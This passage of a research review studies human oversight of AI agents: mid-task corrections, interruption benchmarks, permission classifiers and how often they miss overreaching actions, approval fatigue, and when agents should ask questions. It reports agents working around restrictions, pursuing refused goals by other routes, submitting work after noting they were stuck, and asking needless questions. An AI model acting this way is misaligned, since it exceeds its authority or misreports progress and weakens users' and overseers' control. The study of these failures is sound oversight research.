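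Where the harness puts the message can also affect what else the model reads. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors an agent and corrects it automatically, either by adding the correction to the end of a tool result or by inserting it as a separate user message. Qwen3's standard template removes all the agent's earlier thoughts when a correction arrives as a user message partway through a task, but keeps them when the correction is part of a tool result.

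If the harness cancels a step while the model is still reasoning, it can either keep or discard the unfinished reasoning. Keeping it saves work, but that reasoning was aimed at the old goal. Zou and colleagues cite *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025), which found severe drops in performance when users interrupted a model's reasoning or changed the problem partway through.

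A correction probably works best before the model has settled on an action. In Okcu and colleagues' grid world, an added sentence changed the agent's choice less often when the agent already strongly favored a different move. A model that can reason about the correction before acting might respond differently.

### Editing a thought

Yao and colleagues demonstrated thought editing in one ALFWorld game, in which the agent had to retrieve a keychain. Left alone, the agent failed because its thought at step 17 (counting thoughts as steps) contained an invented claim. A person removed the false sentence from that thought and added some hints to the thought at step 23. The agent then reasoned sensibly, chose the right actions and completed the task. The researchers present this as a new form of collaboration, since the person only had to edit a couple of thoughts and could leave the actions to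 the agent.

The edits very likely caused the success. In ALFWorld the model always wrote the most probable next token, so a second run without edits should have failed in the same way.

But this is a single game, so it doesn't show how often such edits work. The person already knew what had gone wrong, which a user in the middle of a task often doesn't. The hints may also have helped because of the information in them, so an ordinary message might have worked as well. Yao and colleagues didn't make that comparison and left a systematic study to future work.

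Later experiments suggest that the effect of an edit depends on which part of the text a person changes. In the file-lock experiment, changing a stated fact but not the plan almost never changed the agent's decision. A person who corrects a false fact should therefore also change any decision in the text that is based on it.

Editing a false thought also doesn't undo any actions the agent has already taken because of it. Researchers can restart a game and replay the moves up to the edited thought, but a user can't reset a mailbox this way.

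### Taking over, stopping and undoing

Magentic-UI's users can take control of the live browser at any time, for instance if the agent gets stuck on a page. When they hand it back, the agent can see the new state of the page but not the reason for it. If the user removes a ticket from the cart while the agent's plan still includes it, the agent may add it again unless the user explains the change in the chat. Similarly, if a programmer fixes a file by hand while an agent is working in a terminal, the version the agent read earlier is still in its context, and it may work from that version until it opens the file again.

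The effect of stopping an agent depends on when the user does it. While the model is writing, no tool has run, so the harness can discard the text without consequences. While a tool is running, the harness can end the program but can't reverse what it has done. If the user stops a script after it has deleted 400 of 1,000 files, those 400 stay deleted. An order that has already reached a shop's server may go through even if the agent then stops.

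If the run resumes, the model's context needs to include the fact that its last call was cut off. Otherwise, the model might continue as if the call had succeeded, or repeat it and do part of the work twice.

To undo an action cleanly, the harness has to restore both the environment and the agent's context. Suppose the agent edits a file and the user restores the old version. If the edit is still in the context, the agent may build on a change that no longer exists. If the harness instead rewinds the conversation but leaves the edited file in place, the agent will find a change it has no record of making.

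Some actions can't be undone. Magentic-UI runs its browser, code and files inside a container, an isolated environment that protects the user's own computer, but the agent can still take actions that have real effects outside it, such as ordering a pizza.

It can also be hard for a user to tell how far back to go to correct an agent. Zhao and colleagues examined 83 failed runs in the banking part of τ-bench and traced 78 of them to a wrong or missing action. In 62 of the 78, the agent made its first mistake before the step at which the run failed. The median gap between the two was four required steps, and the longest was 26. On average, about three more errors followed the first. A user who corrects only the error they can see will often leave the original mistake in place.

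### Testing agents with a change of mind

Zou and colleagues built InterruptBench from 165 WebArena tasks on five websites. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an opening request and a later message that together mean the same as the original. Each task has three versions. The later message adds a missing requirement in the first, corrects a mistake in the second, and withdraws an unnecessary restriction in the third.

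The agent first works on the opening request until it finishes. The benchmark then replays the first 60% of its actions, inserts the message and lets the agent continue. For comparison, Zou and colleagues also used the user's final wishes to score the runs without the message. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, first without the message and then with it.

| Model | Requirement added | Mistake corrected | Restriction withdrawn |
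|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

Opus completed 91 tasks when it received a message adding a requirement, and 22 when it didn't. All six models clearly used the new information. The gain was smallest when the message withdrew a restriction, because the agents often found the right answer even with the restriction in place. Zou and colleagues had intended every message to be essential, but many that withdrew a restriction evidently weren't.

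Zou and colleagues never gave the models the complete request at the start, so their results don't establish their conclusion that handling interruptions is still "a persistent bottleneck". Opus failed 74 of the tasks with an added requirement, but some of those may have been too hard for it under any conditions.

In a second experiment, Zou and colleagues varied when the message arrived, which gives some idea of how much the interruption itself hurts. If changing course were the main difficulty, agents should handle an early message better than a late one, because they have done less work on the wrong request. Sonnet fits this pattern slightly, with a success rate of 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through the run and 42% when it came four fifths of the way through. Opus's success rate instead rose from 47% to 57%. At least for Opus, the strongest model, the difficulty of the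 tasks may explain more of the failures than the interruptions do.

Agents that adapted usually did so quickly. Success rates climbed for about ten actions after the message and then leveled off. In the version with added requirements, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks by the tenth action and 55% by the thirtieth. Of the runs that hadn't succeeded after ten actions, only about one in ten succeeded later (some had already ended with a wrong answer). So ten actions after a correction seems a good time for the user to check on the agent again.

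Adding a requirement mostly led the models to write more rather than take more actions. The average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, while output rose by 138 tokens per task (8%) for Opus and 1,699 (44%) for Haiku. Haiku's biggest increase, about 2,600 tokens, came in tasks it failed both with and without the message. Withdrawing a restriction reduced Opus's average number of actions from 20 to 12.

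Zou and colleagues also tried up to three messages per task, mixing the three kinds. Opus completed 5% of the tasks with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. This rise is expected because the agent doesn't have the full request until the last message arrives. Opus did better, at 55%, when a single message supplied everything that was missing. DeepSeek also did better with a single message (30%) than with three (21%), while Haiku completed about 38% either way. Several changes of mind seem harder for some models than one, although the mix of messages also differed.

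All six models are from 2025. Agents have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably score higher. The benchmark is also easier than real life in one respect, because its messages never make finished work invalid, so the agent doesn't have to cancel an order or take back something it has sent.

### How corrections get lost

In one InterruptBench task, the agent had to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. It entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point on a map site and clicked "Go". The user then added that the trip should start from Randyland, another place in the city. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported the times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the site recalculate both routes before answering.

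An agent can read and even acknowledge a correction while a form, a file or a half-finished calculation still contains the old request. A reply such as "Got it, starting from Randyland" shows only that the message reached the model, but users can check for leftovers by looking at the page itself.

Agents may also follow a correction at first and break it later. In AgentTether, a second model reads the record of a failed run and writes specific instructions, such as not to call a certain tool, which the agent receives at the start of its next attempt. Zhao and colleagues followed 173 of these attempts and recorded when the agent first broke an instruction in each. Right after the correction, the agent was still following every instruction in 99% of attempts. This fell to 71% by the fifth tool call and about half by the thirteenth.

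Zhao and colleagues think that the agent drifts back to its old behavior as more steps pass after the correction. Their figures fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the correction keeps its full effect but the agent has a constant chance of breaking it at each step. A run counts as a failure from its first violation onward, so the share of runs still following the correction can only go down. With a 5% chance of a violation at each step, that share would be 77% after five steps and 51% after 13. Under either explanation, the longer an agent works after a correction, the more likely it is to break it.

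Reminders during the run help. Of the 83 banking tasks that had failed at first, 22 succeeded when the agent just tried again, and 39 succeeded when it received the written correction at the start. When AgentTether also stepped in during the run, 49 succeeded. AgentTether waits between corrections and requires evidence of a problem before it steps in, because too many interruptions can lead an agent away from its task. A model wrote all of these corrections, so the effect of a person's corrections might last longer or fade sooner.

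In a very long run, the correction can disappear from the context when the harness replaces old messages with a summary. An instruction from the middle of the task is as easy to lose this way as one from the beginning. According to Zhuang and colleagues, these summaries often leave out things the user needs, though they give no figures. AgentClick lets the user edit the summary before the system saves it. Users can then restore a lost instruction, but they have to notice that it is missing, and they may have sent it hours earlier.

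## Does human supervision improve results and prevent harm?

Supervision improves an agent's results when the person has information the agent lacks, such as what they really want or where the agent went wrong. It prevents much less harm when the person only approves actions one at a time. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. A permission classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, blocked 937.

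### Working alongside an agent

*CowPilot*, by Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), compares an agent working alone, a person working alone, and the two working together. CowPilot is a browser extension. The agent highlights its next action on the page, explains it, and carries it out after five seconds unless the person objects. The person can take over at any time, and when the agent resumes, it sees what they did. Three of the researchers played the human role on 27 WebArena tasks.

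| Who does the work | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | – |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | – |
| Llama 8B and a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| A person alone | 89% | – | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the person took 15.2% of the steps and the success rate doubled. People mostly stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or clicked on something obviously wrong. The person and agent together beat a person working alone by fewer than two tasks out of 27, which could easily be chance. The large reduction in the number of steps the person had to take is a firmer result. But the step count understates the person's effort, because they had five seconds to stop each action and so had to watch all of them.

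In *Collaborative Gym*, by Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), 99 people from outside the research team worked with a GPT-4o agent on travel plans, data analyses, and related-work sections of research papers. The person and the agent could both send messages or edit the shared document at any time. Users preferred the joint result to one the agent had produced alone for 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the analyses and 66% of the related-work sections.

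Part of this gain comes from extra information, because the agent with a partner could ask which cities the traveler wanted to see, while the agent working alone had only the original request. Some participants may also have favored work they had helped to produce.

Working with a user also has drawbacks. When a language model played the user and each team had 30 steps, teams finished less often than agents alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered a travel plan in 99% of cases alone and 68% with the simulated user. The team's rate rose to 94% when the agent first had to decide whether to act, send a message or wait. The plans that teams finished were better, with average scores of 0.65 and 0.68 out of 1 for the two kinds of team and 0.58 for the agent alone.

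Real users always got a result because they kept pushing for one. Even so, Shao and colleagues found communication failures, such as agents giving no progress updates, in 65% of the sessions. In 40% of sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by ignoring earlier feedback.

*Magentic-UI* (2025), which introduced Microsoft's system, also tested its agent with simulated users. Alone, the agent succeeded on 30.3% of 162 GAIA tasks. With a stronger model as the user, it succeeded on 42.6% and asked for help on only 4.3%. With a user that had a human-written plan for each task, it succeeded on 51.9% and asked for help on 10%.

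The simulated user answered the agent's questions, commented on its plan, and supplied the final answer whenever the agent didn't. In the condition with the human-written plans, it supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29. The whole gain over the agent alone was about 35 tasks, so the simulated user may have solved many of those itself. The paper presents this result as evidence for the value of "lightweight" feedback, but supplying answers goes further than that, and a real user rarely has a worked solution at hand.

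All three studies used models from 2024 or early 2025, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) collected new records of when people step in, but it again used CowPilot with GPT-4o. A current agent would complete more of these tasks alone, so a person would have less to add.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better agents seem to need less correction, but the figures don't show what would have happened without the remaining interventions.

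### One dangerous command

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of Claude's requests to run an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 of every 100 commands were safe. To find out whether people notice danger, researchers have to show them an action already known to be dangerous.

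Anthropic ran this study through a research vendor. The testers worked on programming tasks in an environment set up for the study, and they knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the harness replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did nothing. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only the testers or only the classifier stopped, and the other figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

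| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89.0%. The testers became less careful as they answered more requests, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

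This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Many didn't read it, didn't understand it or didn't think it mattered in a test.

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5%. If their decisions had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too.

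The 13.6% rate may not hold for developers in general. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they could reasonably assume that a study wouldn't let them do real damage. Anthropic also sells the product and published the result to explain a change in its default settings. But even if developers caught such commands four times as often in their own projects, they would catch only about 54%, well below the classifier's rate.

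A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured only missed dangers. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, so the classifier's score means little without its false-alarm rate.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts the main conclusion, writing in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that the classifier is a better solution than constant confirmation requests. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

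Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model labeled 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the classifier sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

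### How a permission classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's design. In auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

1. The harness immediately runs actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. It also runs edits to files inside the project, since the user can review them later.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the tool results.
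3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, it looks again and reasons before deciding.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the refusal with an explanation and can try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the person.

Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by writing that the user had implicitly agreed to a deletion. But without that reasoning, the classifier can't always check where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

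The quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4%, but the full system missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistakenly treated the action as one the user had approved. If a user asks Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), for example, the classifier may wrongly treat that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

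Anthropic writes that the classifier is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" when the stakes are high. This is compatible with the tester study because that study compared the classifier with typical reviewers, not careful ones.

Gomes and McPeak describe a similar feature of the code editor Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Its classifier can open files before deciding whether to block an action, because a command such as `python script.py` may be harmless or destructive depending on what the script contains. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and only about 7% of chats include an interruption. Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions it lets through.

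### When the request is vague

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates on requests that don't specify what the agent may act on. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old files without saying exactly which. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviewed. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

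In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same requests to find out why classifiers fail. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's reference answer allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this limit. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the classifier approved.

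The classifiers in three products often approved actions outside the allowed scope. Claude Code's approved 13 of 24 such actions, Codex's 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's 28 of 35. But 132 of these 143 actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. The classifiers had no access to the rule, so most of these errors are weak evidence about how well they judge actions.

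Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state the scope, for example that the agent may delete only files owned by a certain user. They reran the classifiers on the same actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Same, with scope stated | Allowed actions blocked, original request | Same, with scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
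| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell. (Claude Code's 67% differs from its original 13 of 24 because the classifier's decisions vary. Across three rounds it approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.) Switching to a stronger model didn't reduce Codex's or Qwen Code's errors on the original requests. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action.

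A clear statement of scope therefore helped more than a better classifier. Ordinary users will find it harder to write one, though, because the researchers derived theirs from the reference answers, while a user has to think of details such as the colleague's files in advance.

Neither study tested people on these tasks. A user who reads "delete Sam's files" in an approval request would know at once that they had meant only their own files, which is information the classifier lacks. But this helps only if the request shows whose files would be deleted and the user reads it.

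### How people supervise in practice

Approval requests often don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

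Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code wouldn't reveal, for example, that the agent had opened a file of passwords.

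Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

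In the same survey, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the person had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. This fits the contrast between plans and action requests in Claude Code. People seem much more willing to object to the direction of an agent's work than to a single command.

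An agent can also misunderstand a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. This helps if the person objected only to the method, but if they objected to the goal, the agent may still pursue it by a permitted route.

Experienced users rely less on approvals. In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

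That explanation is plausible, but the data don't rule out others. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Those who reached 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up early. The study covers one company's product, used mostly for programming, where people can test the result. An interruption also doesn't mean the user prevented harm. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

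Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests, so for many users the realistic alternative to a classifier was no check at all. In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so the earlier figures describe habits formed under different settings.

### Approve every action, or be ready to step in?

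Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at it. They start with attention, arguing that an agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than a person can follow while also trying to do their own work. Since most actions need no correction, people stop looking closely.

A programmer who rarely writes code gets less practice at the judgment needed to catch a serious mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system improves.

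Finally, the decline could feed back into training. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work, approvals from tired users reward agents for plans that are easy to skim and accept.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The drop from 17% to 5% in the tester study supports the claim about attention, but it shows fatigue within one session, not a lasting loss. The evidence on skill comes largely from other kinds of automation and AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Nobody has yet measured the predicted training loop in agents.

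One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in the middle of a plan. Another objection is that clearer displays will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that clearer displays help, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation either.

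The researchers propose changes to both software and working conditions. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a whole, instead of asking about each step. Employers could plant known errors to check whether supervisors are still paying attention, and give a break to those who miss one. The researchers acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

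In its February study, Anthropic had already argued against rules that require approval of every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wrote that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues both reject routine approval clicks, but they differ on how easily a person can stay ready to intervene. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, while Mitchell and colleagues think passive monitoring erodes the awareness people need. Counting interruptions can't settle the disagreement, because the count leaves out serious mistakes that nobody noticed.

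Interviews give some support to the idea that human supervision improves results and prevents harm. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent for errors, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But 11 also switched to other work while they waited, and participants mostly found the agent's trace hard to read.

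The researchers then built a side chat that points out decisions the agent has made on its own. In a test with 16 people, it helped them notice gaps in their instructions but increased their mental workload.

Someone watching an agent can catch a slow mistake, such as ten minutes spent on the wrong approach, but can't react in time to stop a single command that deletes a database. This is a reason to keep approvals but require them only for actions that people can't undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls would ask for approval about eight times. The estimate relies on Claude's own reading of the calls, but even several times as many requests would leave people more time to read each one than if they had to approve every call. Participants in Magentic-UI's user study made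 a similar distinction. Half of the 12 thought the agent didn't need permission to add items to a cart, while several wanted it to ask before payments.

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and intervene or override it, while staying alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. This is closer to requiring that people be able to step in than to requiring that they approve every action. The duty doesn't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

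## When should an agent stop and ask, and can it learn this from corrections?

An agent should stop and ask when the expected harm from guessing is greater than the burden of interrupting the person. Training can improve an agent's questions, and corrections are one source of training data. But people correct only the mistakes they notice, and they notice a needless question much more easily than a wrong guess.

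### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance that the agent has misread the request, L the loss if it acts on the misreading, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If an answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

p × L > c.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure which of two folders a user means, and asking would take two minutes of the user's time. If a wrong guess would waste 60 minutes, the expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes, so the agent should ask. If a wrong guess would waste five minutes, the expected loss is half a minute, so the agent should go ahead.

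Irreversible actions raise L because the user can't limit the damage by noticing the mistake and undoing it. If a mistaken deletion would destroy 40 hours of work, the two-minute question is worthwhile even if the chance of a misreading is only 0.1%.

The rule is a special case of a more general one that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to language-model agents. The agent assigns a probability b(θ) to each thing θ the user might want. An action a has utility U(θ, a), so the best the agent can expect if it acts now is

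V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

An answer y would change the agent's beliefs to b_y. The value of a question q is the expected improvement,

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

and the agent asks if this exceeds c. With two possible readings and an answer that reveals the right one, VoI(q) is just p × L. But if the user doesn't know the answer, or every answer would lead to the same action, the question is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this point. Its tasks are optimization problems, so a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

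Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one alternative, the model kept asking until its confidence passed a threshold, regardless of how much was at stake.

The hardest quantity to estimate is p. Dong and colleagues have the model write down the probabilities, so any interpretation the model doesn't generate gets no probability. An agent can therefore be very confident because it missed what the user meant.

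### What deployed agents do

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. These were its most common reasons for stopping:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
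| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If p and L are higher on harder tasks, an agent following the rule should ask more often on them. But Anthropic acknowledges that the figures don't show that Claude asked at the right moments or that its questions were necessary. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan before it starts, may also have affected how often Claude asked.

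### Agents that guess

Controlled tests can show whether an agent asks when it needs to. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, blurred or contradicted necessary information in 300 software and database tasks, creating three to five gaps in each. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. The agent can call a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool gives the missing information if a question targets a gap, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

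The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

These drops look especially large because an agent must resolve every gap to pass the benchmark. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 13% of attempts. The share of gaps resolved, which measures asking more directly, ranged from 14% to 61% on the database tasks and from 24% to 36% on the software tasks.

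The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, whereas Claude often did. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

An agent can't always find the gaps at the start. When Claude had only the task description and couldn't explore the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. If agents had to ask all their questions before starting, they would miss many of the important ones.

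Agents also ask too few questions in other tests. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one in which all ten models tended to ask too little, and another in which agents invented missing details for their tool calls. Agents can also fail to stop when they lack permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

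### Agents that ask too much

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies the opposite error, in which an agent asks for clarification it doesn't need. For example, a user tells an agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, even though only one is addressed to Sam. According to the paper's introduction, the models asked such questions on 82–93% of unambiguous requests, but the detailed results give 84–90% for four of the models and 36% for the fifth, Phi-4.

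These rates don't describe agents in general. The models had 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers chose ones that asked too often but sometimes acted directly. Several other candidates always asked or never did.

Needless questions also differ in how much they cost the user. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge each question

1 + e + w

units of attention, where e runs from 0 for a question that is easy to read and answer to 1 for a very hard one, and w runs from 0 for a valuable question to 1 for one the agent could have avoided. A language model scores both. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort.

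Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service tasks with a simulated user. The reward below is the benchmarks' own score, and both columns run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| Value-of-information test | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
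| Same limit, with each question checked against memory | 43.9 | 12.0 |

The limit more than halved the demand on people's attention, and the agents kept about 90% of their reward. The 90% figure overstates how much of the benefit of asking they kept, because the reward includes whatever they could have earned without asking.

The value-of-information test, adapted from Dong and colleagues' method, did worse on both measures than allowing unlimited questions. The adapted version estimates how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, so this result doesn't fully test the original rule. Still, it suggests that a sound rule can perform badly when a model has to estimate its inputs.

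Models also differed in how well they chose their questions. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any other model. How often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained from asking.

### When the answer comes too late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. The researchers removed one piece of information from each request and supplied it at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The goal and input results come from MCP-Atlas, and the constraint results come from SWE-bench Pro.

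| When the information arrived | Goal (what to produce) | Input (which data to use) | Constraint (a rule to follow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80 | 57 | 81 |
| 10% of the way through | 78 | 46 | 81 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 | – |
| 50% | 44 | 36 | – |
| 70% | 39 | 32 | – |
| 90% | 39 | 25 | 68 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 56 |

Learning the goal early helped almost as much as having it from the start, but by 70% of the way through, learning it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to the share of the work that already depends on the missing information. If that share is C, an answer is worth at most 1 − C times its value at the start. In the folder example with a 60-minute loss, an answer that comes when 70% of the loss can't be recovered saves at most 0.1 × 60 × 0.3 = 1.8 minutes, which is less than the time lost by asking.

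In the table, clarification in the second half of a task left the agent worse off than never asking only when it concerned input information. Late information about the goal made almost no difference, and a late constraint still raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. The paper's abstract goes further than these results, claiming that any clarification in the second half is worse than never asking. The samples are also small, with as few as five combinations of task and model for one type of information. In InterruptBench, Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better with later messages.

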